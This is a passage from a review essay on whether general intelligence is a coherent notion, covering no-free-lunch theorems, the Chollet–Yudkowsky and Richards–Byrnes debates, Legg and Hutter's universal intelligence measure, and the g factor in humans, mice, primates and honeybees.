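So if one algorithm does very well on 50 problems, every other algorithm does equally well on 50 problems, though perhaps different ones. Averaged over every possible landscape, a hiker looking for the highest point does no better by always walking uphill than by always walking downhill. Walking uphill works better in real landscapes because high points tend to be next to other high points. In most of the landscapes the theorem covers, the height of one spot has nothing to do with the height of the next.

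Strauss and Balasubramanian explain in *No Free Lunch* that the versions of the theorem for search, optimisation and generalisation all stem from the same basic insight. The version for generalisation is easy to check by hand. Suppose there are two doors, A and B, and each may or may not hide a prize. A player opens door A and has to guess whether there is a prize behind door B. There are four possible cases and four fixed rules for guessing.

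| Prize behind A? | Prize behind B? | "Same as A" | "Opposite of A" | "Always yes" | "Always no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Times right | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Every rule is right half the time, the same as a coin toss. Opening door A rules out two of the four cases, but door B has a prize in one of the remaining two and not in the other, so the player has learned nothing about door B.

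The tie depends on giving all four cases equal weight. Suppose instead that the doors match 90% of the time, so that each matching case has a probability of 45% and each of the others 5%. "Same as A" is now right 90% of the time and "opposite of A" only 10%, while the other two rules stay at 50%.

Igel and Toussaint worked out how often all search algorithms perform equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems. This happens only if the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling a problem's values among the options always gives another problem in the set. For example, suppose exactly one of four options is a winner, and each is equally likely to be it. This set is closed, and every order of search takes 2.5 trials on average to find the winner. If the fourth option never wins, the set is not closed. A searcher who leaves that option until last then takes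 2 trials on average, while one who starts with it takes 3.

Closed sets are rare. With four options and two possible values, there are 65,535 non-empty sets of problems, and Igel and Toussaint's formula implies that only 31 are closed. The share shrinks extremely fast as the number of options grows. Igel and Toussaint also show that ordinary constraints on real problems prevent them from forming closed sets. For instance, if the best option is never right beside the worst one, the set isn't closed, because some shuffle would put them side by side.

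Wolpert and Macready themselves wrote that the problems people face are certainly not all equally likely. But they warned that knowing problems have some structure isn't enough, because an algorithm has to fit the particular structure they have. For example, a player who bets on matching doors will do badly in a building where they usually differ.

### What Chollet and Richards took from the theorem

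François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem in a 2017 essay on why he thought an intelligence explosion was impossible. "There is no such thing as 'general' intelligence," he wrote, adding that the theorem lets us know this for a fact. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argued that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human, and that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. These passages appear in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

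Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, was more careful in a 2022 podcast interview, which Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, quotes at length in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards first said it was "mathematically proven" that an AGI good at literally any task could not exist. He then conceded that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do. He said there is no such proof for the tasks we care about.

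Richards still expected generality to have a limit. He argued that a designer must at some point decide where a system will "place its bets", and he doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit. But he accepted that humans prove human-level breadth is possible, and he didn't rule out something broader. His claim was now a prediction about engineering, which he supported with intuition rather than a theorem.

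### Yudkowsky's coin

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet uses a sequence of coin flips. Suppose someone has to predict each flip and knows nothing about the coin except that it has some fixed chance of landing heads. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after M heads and N tails the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Before any flips, it gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%.

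Laplace's rule is no help if every possible sequence of flips is equally likely. In that case, a thousand heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand heads followed by another head, so the best prediction for the next flip is always 50%. This is the no-free-lunch theorem applied to coins. But nobody who had just seen a thousand heads in a row would say 50%, since real coins and machines often keep doing what they have been doing.

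Yudkowsky then compares increasingly general rules. The table shows the probability each rule would assign to heads on the next flip after several hundred flips.

| What produces the flips | "Always 50%" | "Always 73%" | Laplace's rule | A person looking for patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 50% | 73% | About 73% | About 73% |
| A coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 50% | 73% | About 7% | About 7% |
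| Heads, tails, tails, repeated forever | 50% | 73% | About 33% | Near 0% or 100%, and correct |
| A fair coin | 50% | 73% | About 50% | About 50% |

"Always 73%" is a specialized rule. It beats Laplace's rule in the first row because it is right from the first flip. Laplace's rule catches up within a couple of hundred flips and does far better in the second row. A person does as well as Laplace's rule with coins and can also spot the repeating pattern. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction beyond the person. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer could run it, but it would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can generate.

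So some rules are more general than others in worlds that have patterns, and the more general rules do only slightly worse in a world that has none. Yudkowsky claims only that rules far apart in generality can be informally ordered, not that generality can be measured on a scale where a person might be three times as general as Laplace's rule. The informal ordering is enough to answer Chollet. People, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, for which evolution did not prepare them, because the regularities they rely on hold there too. People would also fail if electrons changed their charge at random, but no forecast about AI concerns a universe like that.

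All this assumes that the future will resemble the past. David Hume argued in the 18th century that nobody can prove this without circular reasoning. Sceptics who expect AI to stay narrow because it has been narrow so far rely on the same assumption.

### Whether real data have the right structure

Wolpert and Macready's warning still applies to Yudkowsky's argument, since a learner has to fit the world's structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether modern neural networks fit that structure.

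Goldblum and colleagues measured structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Almost all possible strings have no such shortcut, and fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. They used this fact to prove their own version of the no-free-lunch theorem: if the labels in a large dataset are random, almost certainly no model of limited size can predict them appreciably better than chance.

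Real datasets turned out to be very different from random ones. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the labels in several tables of data and two collections of photographs, then used the networks to compress those labels. Most of the sets of labels shrank to well below the size random labels would need, even after counting the size of the network itself.

Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are related. Goldblum and colleagues next tested them on tables of data on, for example, airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned the tables into "images" by making each column a pixel, although the columns had no spatial arrangement. The networks still predicted well, and the researchers calculated that a general preference for simple solutions accounted for nearly all of this success.

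They found the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3 models of various sizes assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew more complex, and the largest model favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smallest. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings produced simple repeating strings of ones and zeros far more often than chance would.

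These results fill the gap in the argument against Chollet. Learning is possible when data have patterns and the learner prefers patterns of that sort, and Goldblum and colleagues found both conditions in very different fields. People chose these datasets, probably because they expected to find patterns in them. But the forecasts also concern activities such as drug design and hacking, where people already succeed by finding patterns.

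The experiments don't show that one network can be the best at everything. A preference for simplicity helps a learner get started in many fields, but the learner may need much more to excel in any of them. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can do only a limited amount of computation on each input, so they fail at some simple problems.

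### A formula for general intelligence

If some learners are more general than others, it is natural to ask whether one number could measure how general they are. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
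- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions and pays out rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits, on a chosen "reference machine", which is an idealised computer that can run any program.
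- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1,024 times less.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter worked out how some agents would rank. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. It would score lower than a crude program that merely records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats them. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which weights all possible environments by their simplicity and plans perfectly, would get the top score. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank, but suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised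 in handling input from human senses.

The formula matters to the argument about incoherence because it defines general intelligence as a single quantity without contradiction. Critics can reasonably dispute whether the number means anything, and the choice of reference machine is a serious problem. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter argued that switching machines makes little difference, because it lengthens a description by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But each additional bit halves an environment's weight. If agent P gets full reward in one environment and nothing in another, agent Q does the reverse, and the environments take 10 and 20 bits to describe, P scores 1,024 times as much as Q. On a machine that swaps those lengths, Q scores 1,024 times as much as P.

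The effect can be extreme because the simplest environments largely determine the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the rest account for nearly the whole score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter pick any computable way of behaving, then choose a machine that gives great weight to one environment. That environment acts normally as long as the agent behaves in the chosen way, but after the first departure it never gives a reward again. With a suitable machine, any computable way of behaving can score as close to the maximum as one likes, and AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

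Their machines are contrived, so the proof doesn't show how much the scores would differ between machines someone might sensibly choose. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions the possible convention of using the machine with the fewest internal states. That would give everyone the same number, but it wouldn't explain why this number is the right one. Choosing a machine means choosing weights, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about weights applies to the formula too.

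Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues instead that it's pointless to rate software apart from the hardware it runs on and the surroundings in which somebody judges its success. He would compare whole systems, and call one more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This method needs no reference machine, but it can't rank many pairs of systems, such as A and B in the earlier example.

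### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* argues more generally that whether a system counts as an AGI depends on how tasks are weighted. It defines AGI by a list of requirements, including breadth, learning and robustness, and makes each one relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a way of scoring, and a budget of time and computing power. Its first theorem is that a system can count as an AGI under one set of probabilities and not under another. To prove this, the paper compares a world containing only a task the system does well with a world containing only a task it does badly.

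This is correct, but words that depend on such choices, such as "healthy", can still be useful. The paper concludes that claims about AGI are undefined "unless accompanied by explicit formal indexing", and a forecaster can supply that indexing by naming the tasks and the budget.

The paper also claims that no standard of average performance can hold across all distributions of tasks. But its proof shows that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task. So a system that scores at least 0.9 on every task would meet an average standard of 0.9 however often each task came up. The theorem therefore supports the idea of dominance, which ranked system C above the others under any weights in the earlier example.

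A further theorem shows that changing the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. According to the paper's summary, arbitrarily small changes can do this, but the proof establishes a weaker result. It adds a task at which the system fails, and that task's share of the new mix must be larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, the added task must make up more than 5% of the new mix. A smaller change would be enough only for a system that was already close to the limit.

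The paper's last result shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI by inspecting its code. The paper concludes that a plan for self-improvement is ill-posed if it requires the AI to certify its successors in this way. But Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require this certification. A machine could build a successor, test it on a large sample of tasks, and keep it if it did better. The tests might occasionally give misleading results, as they do for human engineers, and that could make the process more dangerous without stopping it.

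### The argument from trade-offs

Richards's remark about placing bets applies to ordinary tasks too, because any real system has limited memory, energy and time. It may also suffer from interference, where learning one task damages its performance at another. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large collection of numbers, so training it on a new task can overwrite numbers it needed for an old one.

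The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the fullest case in *superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay he first published in 2017. He accepts that the theorem averages over all possibilities regardless of how likely they are, and relies instead on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that he thinks holds throughout evolution and engineering. He asks readers to imagine an organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat. It would have to survive more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks evolution could never produce such an organism, even though we can define it, and he thinks the same about a mind that plays perfect Go, tells funny stories, factors huge numbers and plans world domination. Even a moderately good generalist, he argues, would lose to specialists that had given up some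 abilities to excel at others.

Hoel therefore argues that superintelligence is impossible, but he explicitly grants that it is definable, so his argument doesn't support the charge of incoherence. Trade-offs could also prevent machines from being perfect while still allowing them to be far better than people at everything. One commenter on his essay compared his argument to saying that no machine can be superhumanly fast because nothing can exceed the speed of light. The commenter also pointed out that no-free-lunch theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

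Hoel's evidence for interference was thin even in 2017. It consisted mainly of the well-known difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do another, and a study by Julian Togelius in which no simple game-playing program did well across a collection of computer games. Hoel has since added a note acknowledging that single systems now do very well at multiple tasks. He expects AI of about human generality within his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

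*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Hoel and Kelly. It grants that no mind can solve every conceivable problem, but argues that many limits on human minds come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Larger brains use more energy and produce more heat, and if the neurons in the cortex were much smaller, they would start to fire at random. Evolution also had to equip people to digest food, resist disease and get along with their neighbours. An engineer building a machine to solve problems can leave all this out and has a great deal of room for improvement before reaching other limits. A machine might also switch off some abilities while using others, so that a trade-off would last for only one task.

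This reply shows that limits on brains needn't apply to machines, but not where the limits on machines are. The essay also acknowledges that brains still had strong advantages over supercomputers at many fairly basic tasks. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the related doubt that extending intelligence to new domains may be very hard in practice, whatever the theorems imply. It observes that people with computers and organisations are both closer to being generally intelligent than people alone, but have blind spots of their own. Researchers have to measure how much learning one task helps or harms another.

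### A generalist that builds specialists

Byrnes offers a way around trade-offs in which one network needn't contain every skill. He pictures an AGI as something more like a very capable person. If you ask it to fold proteins and it doesn't know how, it downloads AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold doesn't exist yet, it reads the textbooks and tries to invent it. Byrnes suspects that Richards instead pictures an expanded version of today's specialised software, with protein folding, traffic control and conversation all trained into it in advance.

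Byrnes takes "general" to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. Hassabis made the same distinction in his quarrel with LeCun. The no-free-lunch theorem is an argument only against universal ability.

To show how much difference this makes, Byrnes rewrites Richards's list of things that no single system could do, replacing folding proteins and managing traffic with building a system that folds proteins and building a system that manages traffic. Folding proteins has little in common with managing traffic, but designing and building a system to do either one takes similar skills. He asks whether the mathematician John von Neumann, given 30 years, a large budget and all the relevant literature, could have built a state-of-the-art protein folder, a robot traffic guard, or a factory for new materials. His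 answer each time is roughly "maybe". A machine with the same talent could copy itself to work on all three at once, and train a different kind of AI to help with whatever it was bad at.

Richards anticipated part of this in the interview. He said that society is good at both art and science because it calls on different people for each, and that AI could in principle do the same, but he wondered whether the result should be called an AGI. Byrnes says he would certainly call it one. The name makes no difference to a forecast, as with the combined specialists that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

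A builder of specialists is itself a learner, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it as well, but this matters as little here as it did for Laplace's rule. Goldblum and colleagues analyse this case, in which a person or program tries many models on a problem and keeps the best. They calculate that if one chose among 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, the chosen model's error rate on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test.

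But this calculation also shows where Byrnes's argument is weaker. The margin is proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, so with 200 examples it would be ten times as wide, or 34 points, which is nearly useless. At least one of the candidates also has to be good. A builder of specialists could therefore work well for protein shapes, where there is plenty of data to check against, but much less well for running a coup, where von Neumann too would have had difficulty because there are few past cases and no safe way to practise.

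### What the theorems rule out

The mathematics does refute several claims that AGI enthusiasts might make. No learner can beat all others on every possible problem, or learn anything from data with no pattern. Legg and Hutter's formula can't supply an objective intelligence score until someone justifies a choice of reference machine. No test can establish that a system is general without some assumption about the tasks it will face.

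Neither of the two test-case forecasts depends on any of these claims. Diseases have causes that biologists can study, so an AI scientist looking for cures would not be working on random data. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would have to beat people only in this universe, not in every conceivable one, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as much as to machines. None of these proofs addresses whether any machine will ever be capable enough for either forecast to come true.

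In a blog post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of Chollet's case but still believes there is a real chance that we will create a technology that eventually destroys us. He agrees that the debate pays too much attention to "intelligence", and he doubts that it helps to think of computers as a new species. But he disagrees with Chollet about the pace of science, which he thinks has been accelerating because people keep using their tools to make better ones.

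## What studies of human and animal intelligence show

The theorems leave open whether any broad mental ability exists in practice. Psychologists have looked for one in people for over a century, and biologists have more recently looked in mice, apes and bees. Both groups have repeatedly found that scores on very different tests share a statistical factor. This is the best evidence against the critics' claim that general intelligence is not a single quantity, but its strength depends on what the factor measures.

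### One factor from many tests

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea of general intelligence in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He observed that people who do well on some mental tests usually do well on others. Later researchers confirmed this by giving many people many tests and calculating the correlation between each pair of tests, a number that is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations are almost always positive, even between tests as different as defining words and completing visual patterns.

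Researchers then use factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could reproduce these correlations. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, a single variable that correlates at about 0.71 with each test would be enough, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. This variable is the g factor, and in the example it accounts for half the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. Narrower abilities and chance account for the rest.

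*The evolution of general intelligence*, a review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), reports that g typically accounts for around 40% of the variance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the share at 40–60%. On either estimate, two people with the same g can have quite different strengths.

The factor doesn't seem to be just a product of Western schooling. Utah Valley University reports that two of its researchers, Warne and Burningham, reanalysed 97 sets of test results from 31 countries and found the factor in 94. In notes on the website Hypothesis, Warne adds that some of the data came from researchers who doubt the importance of g, such as Robert Sternberg. They had reason to include tests that would break the pattern, but their data showed it too, with three ambiguous exceptions.

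Most psychologists who accept g also accept narrower abilities. John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets did much to settle the matter. Many researchers now use a model that puts g at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as fluid intelligence (skill at solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (skill at using what one already knows). Burkart and colleagues note that g predicts school results, job performance and health better than any single narrower ability does. So g is a useful summary of how people differ, whatever causes it.

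### The same correlations without a general faculty

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that they use for every task. Later psychologists have proposed brain speed, brain size, or the capacity of working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. But van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that no proposal has been generally accepted as the single cause.

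The cause matters because a summary can be useful without measuring any one thing. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) explain the difference between a common cause and a mere summary in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. If several poor thermometers give readings that rise and fall together, the common factor is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many numbers, but it doesn't cause them. Factor analysis can't show whether g is more like temperature or the index.

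Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed how g could be like the index. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his theory, in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, which he called bonds. Suppose there are 100 processes, all independent, so that strength in one says nothing about strength in another. Each test score is the sum of 50 processes picked at random. A process has a one-in-two chance of being in the first test and the same chance of being in the second, so the two tests share about 25. If all the processes vary equally from person to person, the correlation is the number shared divided by the number in each test:

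25 / 50 = 0.5.

A set of tests built like this would have correlations of about 0.5, and factor analysis would find a g that accounts for about half the variance, even though these minds have no general faculty. If each test drew on only 20 processes, two tests would share about 4, and the correlation would fall to 0.2.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests are closely related to g, although they should draw on few processes. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the theory seems to predict a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust, and they think some sampling is inevitable because nobody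 has managed to build a test of just one process.

The 2006 paper offers a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. For example, a better memory helps a child to learn better strategies, and those strategies help the child to remember more. The model comes from ecology, where biologists use similar equations for species that benefit each other:

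dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, added up over every other ability j.

- xᵢ is the level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent of each other. With no mutual help, the final abilities were uncorrelated. When every M was 0.05, the average ability levelled off at about 12 (since 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12), the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. They got nearly the same results when they removed the mutual help and instead gave each person limits that tended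 to be high or low together, as a true general faculty would. In the simplest case the two models predict exactly the same correlations, so researchers could not distinguish them using test scores from a single date, however many they collected.

Researchers can compare the explanations by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and the better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, unlike the rival theories in the study. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined whether g gets stronger with age, as it should if abilities gradually become more closely linked. Among 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, the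 strength of g rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise may have come from differences in the number of tests. Van der Maas and a colleague have disputed the reasoning behind this test. The question is still open, and all three explanations could be partly right.

The mutualism model also shows that abilities can grow explosively without a single quantity of intelligence that feeds on itself, which some critics say an intelligence explosion would require. In the 16-ability model, raising every M from 0.05 to 0.06 lifts the average final level from 12 to 30, and above 1/15 (about 0.067) the abilities never level off. Van der Maas and colleagues avoid such values because children's abilities do level off. We can't tell from the model whether skills such as programming, chip design and planning experiments would reinforce one another that strongly in machines.

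### Gould's and Gardner's objections

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of treating a statistical summary as a real thing inside the head. He also argued that g depends on an arbitrary choice. Suppose some tests are verbal and others spatial. A researcher can describe the scores with one general factor plus a second factor for the contrast between the two kinds of test. Or the researcher can "rotate" the factors to get one verbal factor, one spatial factor and no g. The two descriptions fit the data equally well.

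Psychometricians, who specialise in mental measurement, reply that g doesn't really go away. If people with high verbal scores also tend to have high spatial scores, the verbal and spatial factors correlate, and a second round of analysis finds g above them. Burkart and colleagues report that in a chimpanzee study by Hopkins and colleagues (2014), the rotated results seemed to show no general factor, but the unrotated results did. This supports g as a description of the correlations, but Gould's first charge still applies to anyone who takes g for a physical thing, since Thomson's imaginary minds would pass the same statistical checks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that one can avoid that charge by using g only as shorthand for how people do on a group of tests.

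The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal ones. He pointed to brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and to prodigies who excel at only one thing. Psychometricians answer that scores on tests of different intelligences usually correlate, which they wouldn't if the intelligences were fully independent. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive and large.

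For Gardner to be right under the mutualism model, abilities would have to help each other only within separate groups. The groups would then be independent, and there would be no g. But when van der Maas and colleagues set the help at 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them, they got four distinct factors with a general factor above them. A little interaction between groups is therefore enough to produce g, even if the abilities are otherwise fairly separate. Gardner's case is stronger for abilities that the tests leave out. Burkart and colleagues say that human test batteries typically don't cover social cognition, and that researchers know little about how it relates to general ability. High g is therefore weak evidence that a person, let alone a machine, would be good at winning people over.

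### Whether practice in one skill improves others

If all mental work drew on one faculty that exercise strengthened, practice at one task should improve performance at very different ones. The evidence in people is mixed. Working memory correlates with g at 0.72 on average, so training it is a natural test. Burkart and colleagues report that this training can raise scores on tests of general intelligence, but that some methods don't work and it isn't always clear whether people gain a better memory or just learn better strategies. Van der Maas and colleagues describe transfer between skills as often weak and limited to related abilities.

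Experiments on mice allow more control. Light and colleagues (2010) trained mice on working-memory tasks, and Burkart and colleagues report that the mice then did better across a set of different learning tests. The benefit was smaller when the training demanded less selective attention, so attention probably accounted for much of it. In an earlier experiment, the same group repeatedly put young mice in unfamiliar surroundings. Those mice became more inclined to explore but did no better on the tests as adults.

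Thomson's theory predicts weak transfer, since practice would strengthen only the processes that a task uses. Weak transfer also fits mutualism. In the model with every M at 0.05, raising the limit of one ability by 1 point raises that ability by about 1.14 points and each of the others by only 0.19, an effect that a small study could easily miss. But weak transfer doesn't rule out a general faculty, because practice might not be able to change it, just as height helps in many sports but doesn't increase with training.

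Weak transfer between skills also does not prevent anyone from becoming broadly capable. A person can learn chemistry, Spanish and bookkeeping separately, even if learning one helps little with the others. The obstacle for people is time, and it would be less of an obstacle for a machine that could practise thousands of skills in parallel, even if none of them helped with the others.

### Mice, chimpanzees and honeybees

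Other animals also have something like g. The table gives examples, mostly from Burkart and colleagues. The pheasant results come from *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, and the honeybee results from Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees*.

| Animals | Number of tests | Result |
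|---|---|---|
| Mice, in many studies | Up to 8 | General factor, usually 30–40% of the variance |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | General factor, 48% |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 | Two separate factors, no clear g |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 | General factor, with similar results two years later |
| Pheasants | 4 | First component 35%, but weak correlations, some of them negative |
| Honeybees, two samples | 3 | General factor, 46.8% and 52.3% |

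The evidence for a general factor is best in mice. Matzel and colleagues (2006) gave 43 mice a set of learning tests and also measured their strength, balance, fearfulness and activity. None of these explained the general factor, although mice that explored more tended to score higher. In another study, a mouse's score on the factor predicted how well it could work out the meaning of a new item by ruling out familiar ones. So the factor in mice seems to involve a simple kind of reasoning, not just boldness or fitness.

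The two chimpanzee studies used largely the same tests but reached opposite conclusions about whether chimpanzees have g. The first sorted the tests into physical and social ones before looking for factors, while the second derived the factors from the data. The first study also found no g in the 105 two-year-old children it tested, so its failure to find g in chimpanzees does not prove that they lack it. Both samples were tiny compared with those for the human results, which draw on thousands of people.

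The percentage of variance that a first component explains can also mislead on its own. With four unrelated tests, it must be at least 25%, so the pheasants' 35% is unimpressive. This may partly explain a disagreement about general intelligence across animal species. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations and found an average of only 0.185, which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. Other researchers later extended the same data and reported a general factor that accounted for 30% of the variance. These figures needn't conflict, because if six tests all correlate at 0.185, their first component accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.185) / 6 of the variance, or about 32%.

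The honeybee result needs particular caution because the two samples had only about 29 and 21 bees. Simulated data with no real factor gave about 31% and 33%, not very far below the real figures, and Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues call independent replication crucial. They compare the bees' figures with 45.9% in a large analysis of human data, so if the result holds up, g accounts for at least as much of the variation among bees as among people. That wouldn't make bees as intelligent as people, because the share of variance measures how closely a species' abilities vary together, not how high or broad those abilities are.

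Some biologists object to drawing any conclusion about minds from these factors. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in the title of their reply to Burkart and colleagues, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Burkart and colleagues partly agree, and want researchers to check whether a factor found in animals also predicts reasoning and flexible behaviour, as it does in mice.

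### Attempts to rank species

There is some scientific evidence for ranking primates by intelligence, although Kevin Kelly, in his essay against superhuman AI, said he knew of none for ranking animals. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis by Deaner and colleagues (2006), who combined results from nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, the great apes ranked above all the others, and the factor was strongly related to brain size. Reader and colleagues (2011) instead counted published reports of 62 species using tools, inventing behaviours, learning from each other, extracting hidden food and deceiving each other. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance, and it agreed with the laboratory ranking.

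Studies that test individuals from several species at once have given less support for a general factor. In *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Amici and colleagues analysed 17 tasks taken by 99 apes and monkeys of seven species and found no such factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisy and that several of the species were too close in ability for a ranking to show up. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known.

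It is also hard to test different species fairly. An animal may fail because it is frightened, isn't hungry or can't see the apparatus well. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued that, once researchers allowed for such things, they had no proof that nonhuman vertebrates differed in intelligence at all. Colombo and Scarf (2020), who review this claim in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, agree that there are no differences in kind. They think species differ in degree, mainly in how much a researcher has to adjust the circumstances before an animal can succeed.

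So the evidence for a rough ranking among primates is fair, but there is much less for a ranking that includes Kelly's octopus and squirrel. Some birds that store food have exceptional memories for places without being unusually clever otherwise. Burkart and colleagues conclude that animal minds combine inherited specialisms like this with skills acquired through more general learning. After enough practice, an acquired skill can become as fast and automatic as an inherited one. For example, chimpanzees that grow up among tool users automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. A mind with many specialised skills may therefore have acquired many of them through a general ability to learn, like the AI Steven Byrnes imagined that builds its own specialists.

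### Why g does not measure generality

Even if a single faculty causes g in people, g is a poor measure of how general a mind is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that g is a feature of a population, not of any individual in it. A thousand identical copies of a machine that can do every job people do would all score the same on each test, so there would be no correlations and no g factor, although each machine would be very general. The honeybees have a strong factor but a narrow range of abilities.

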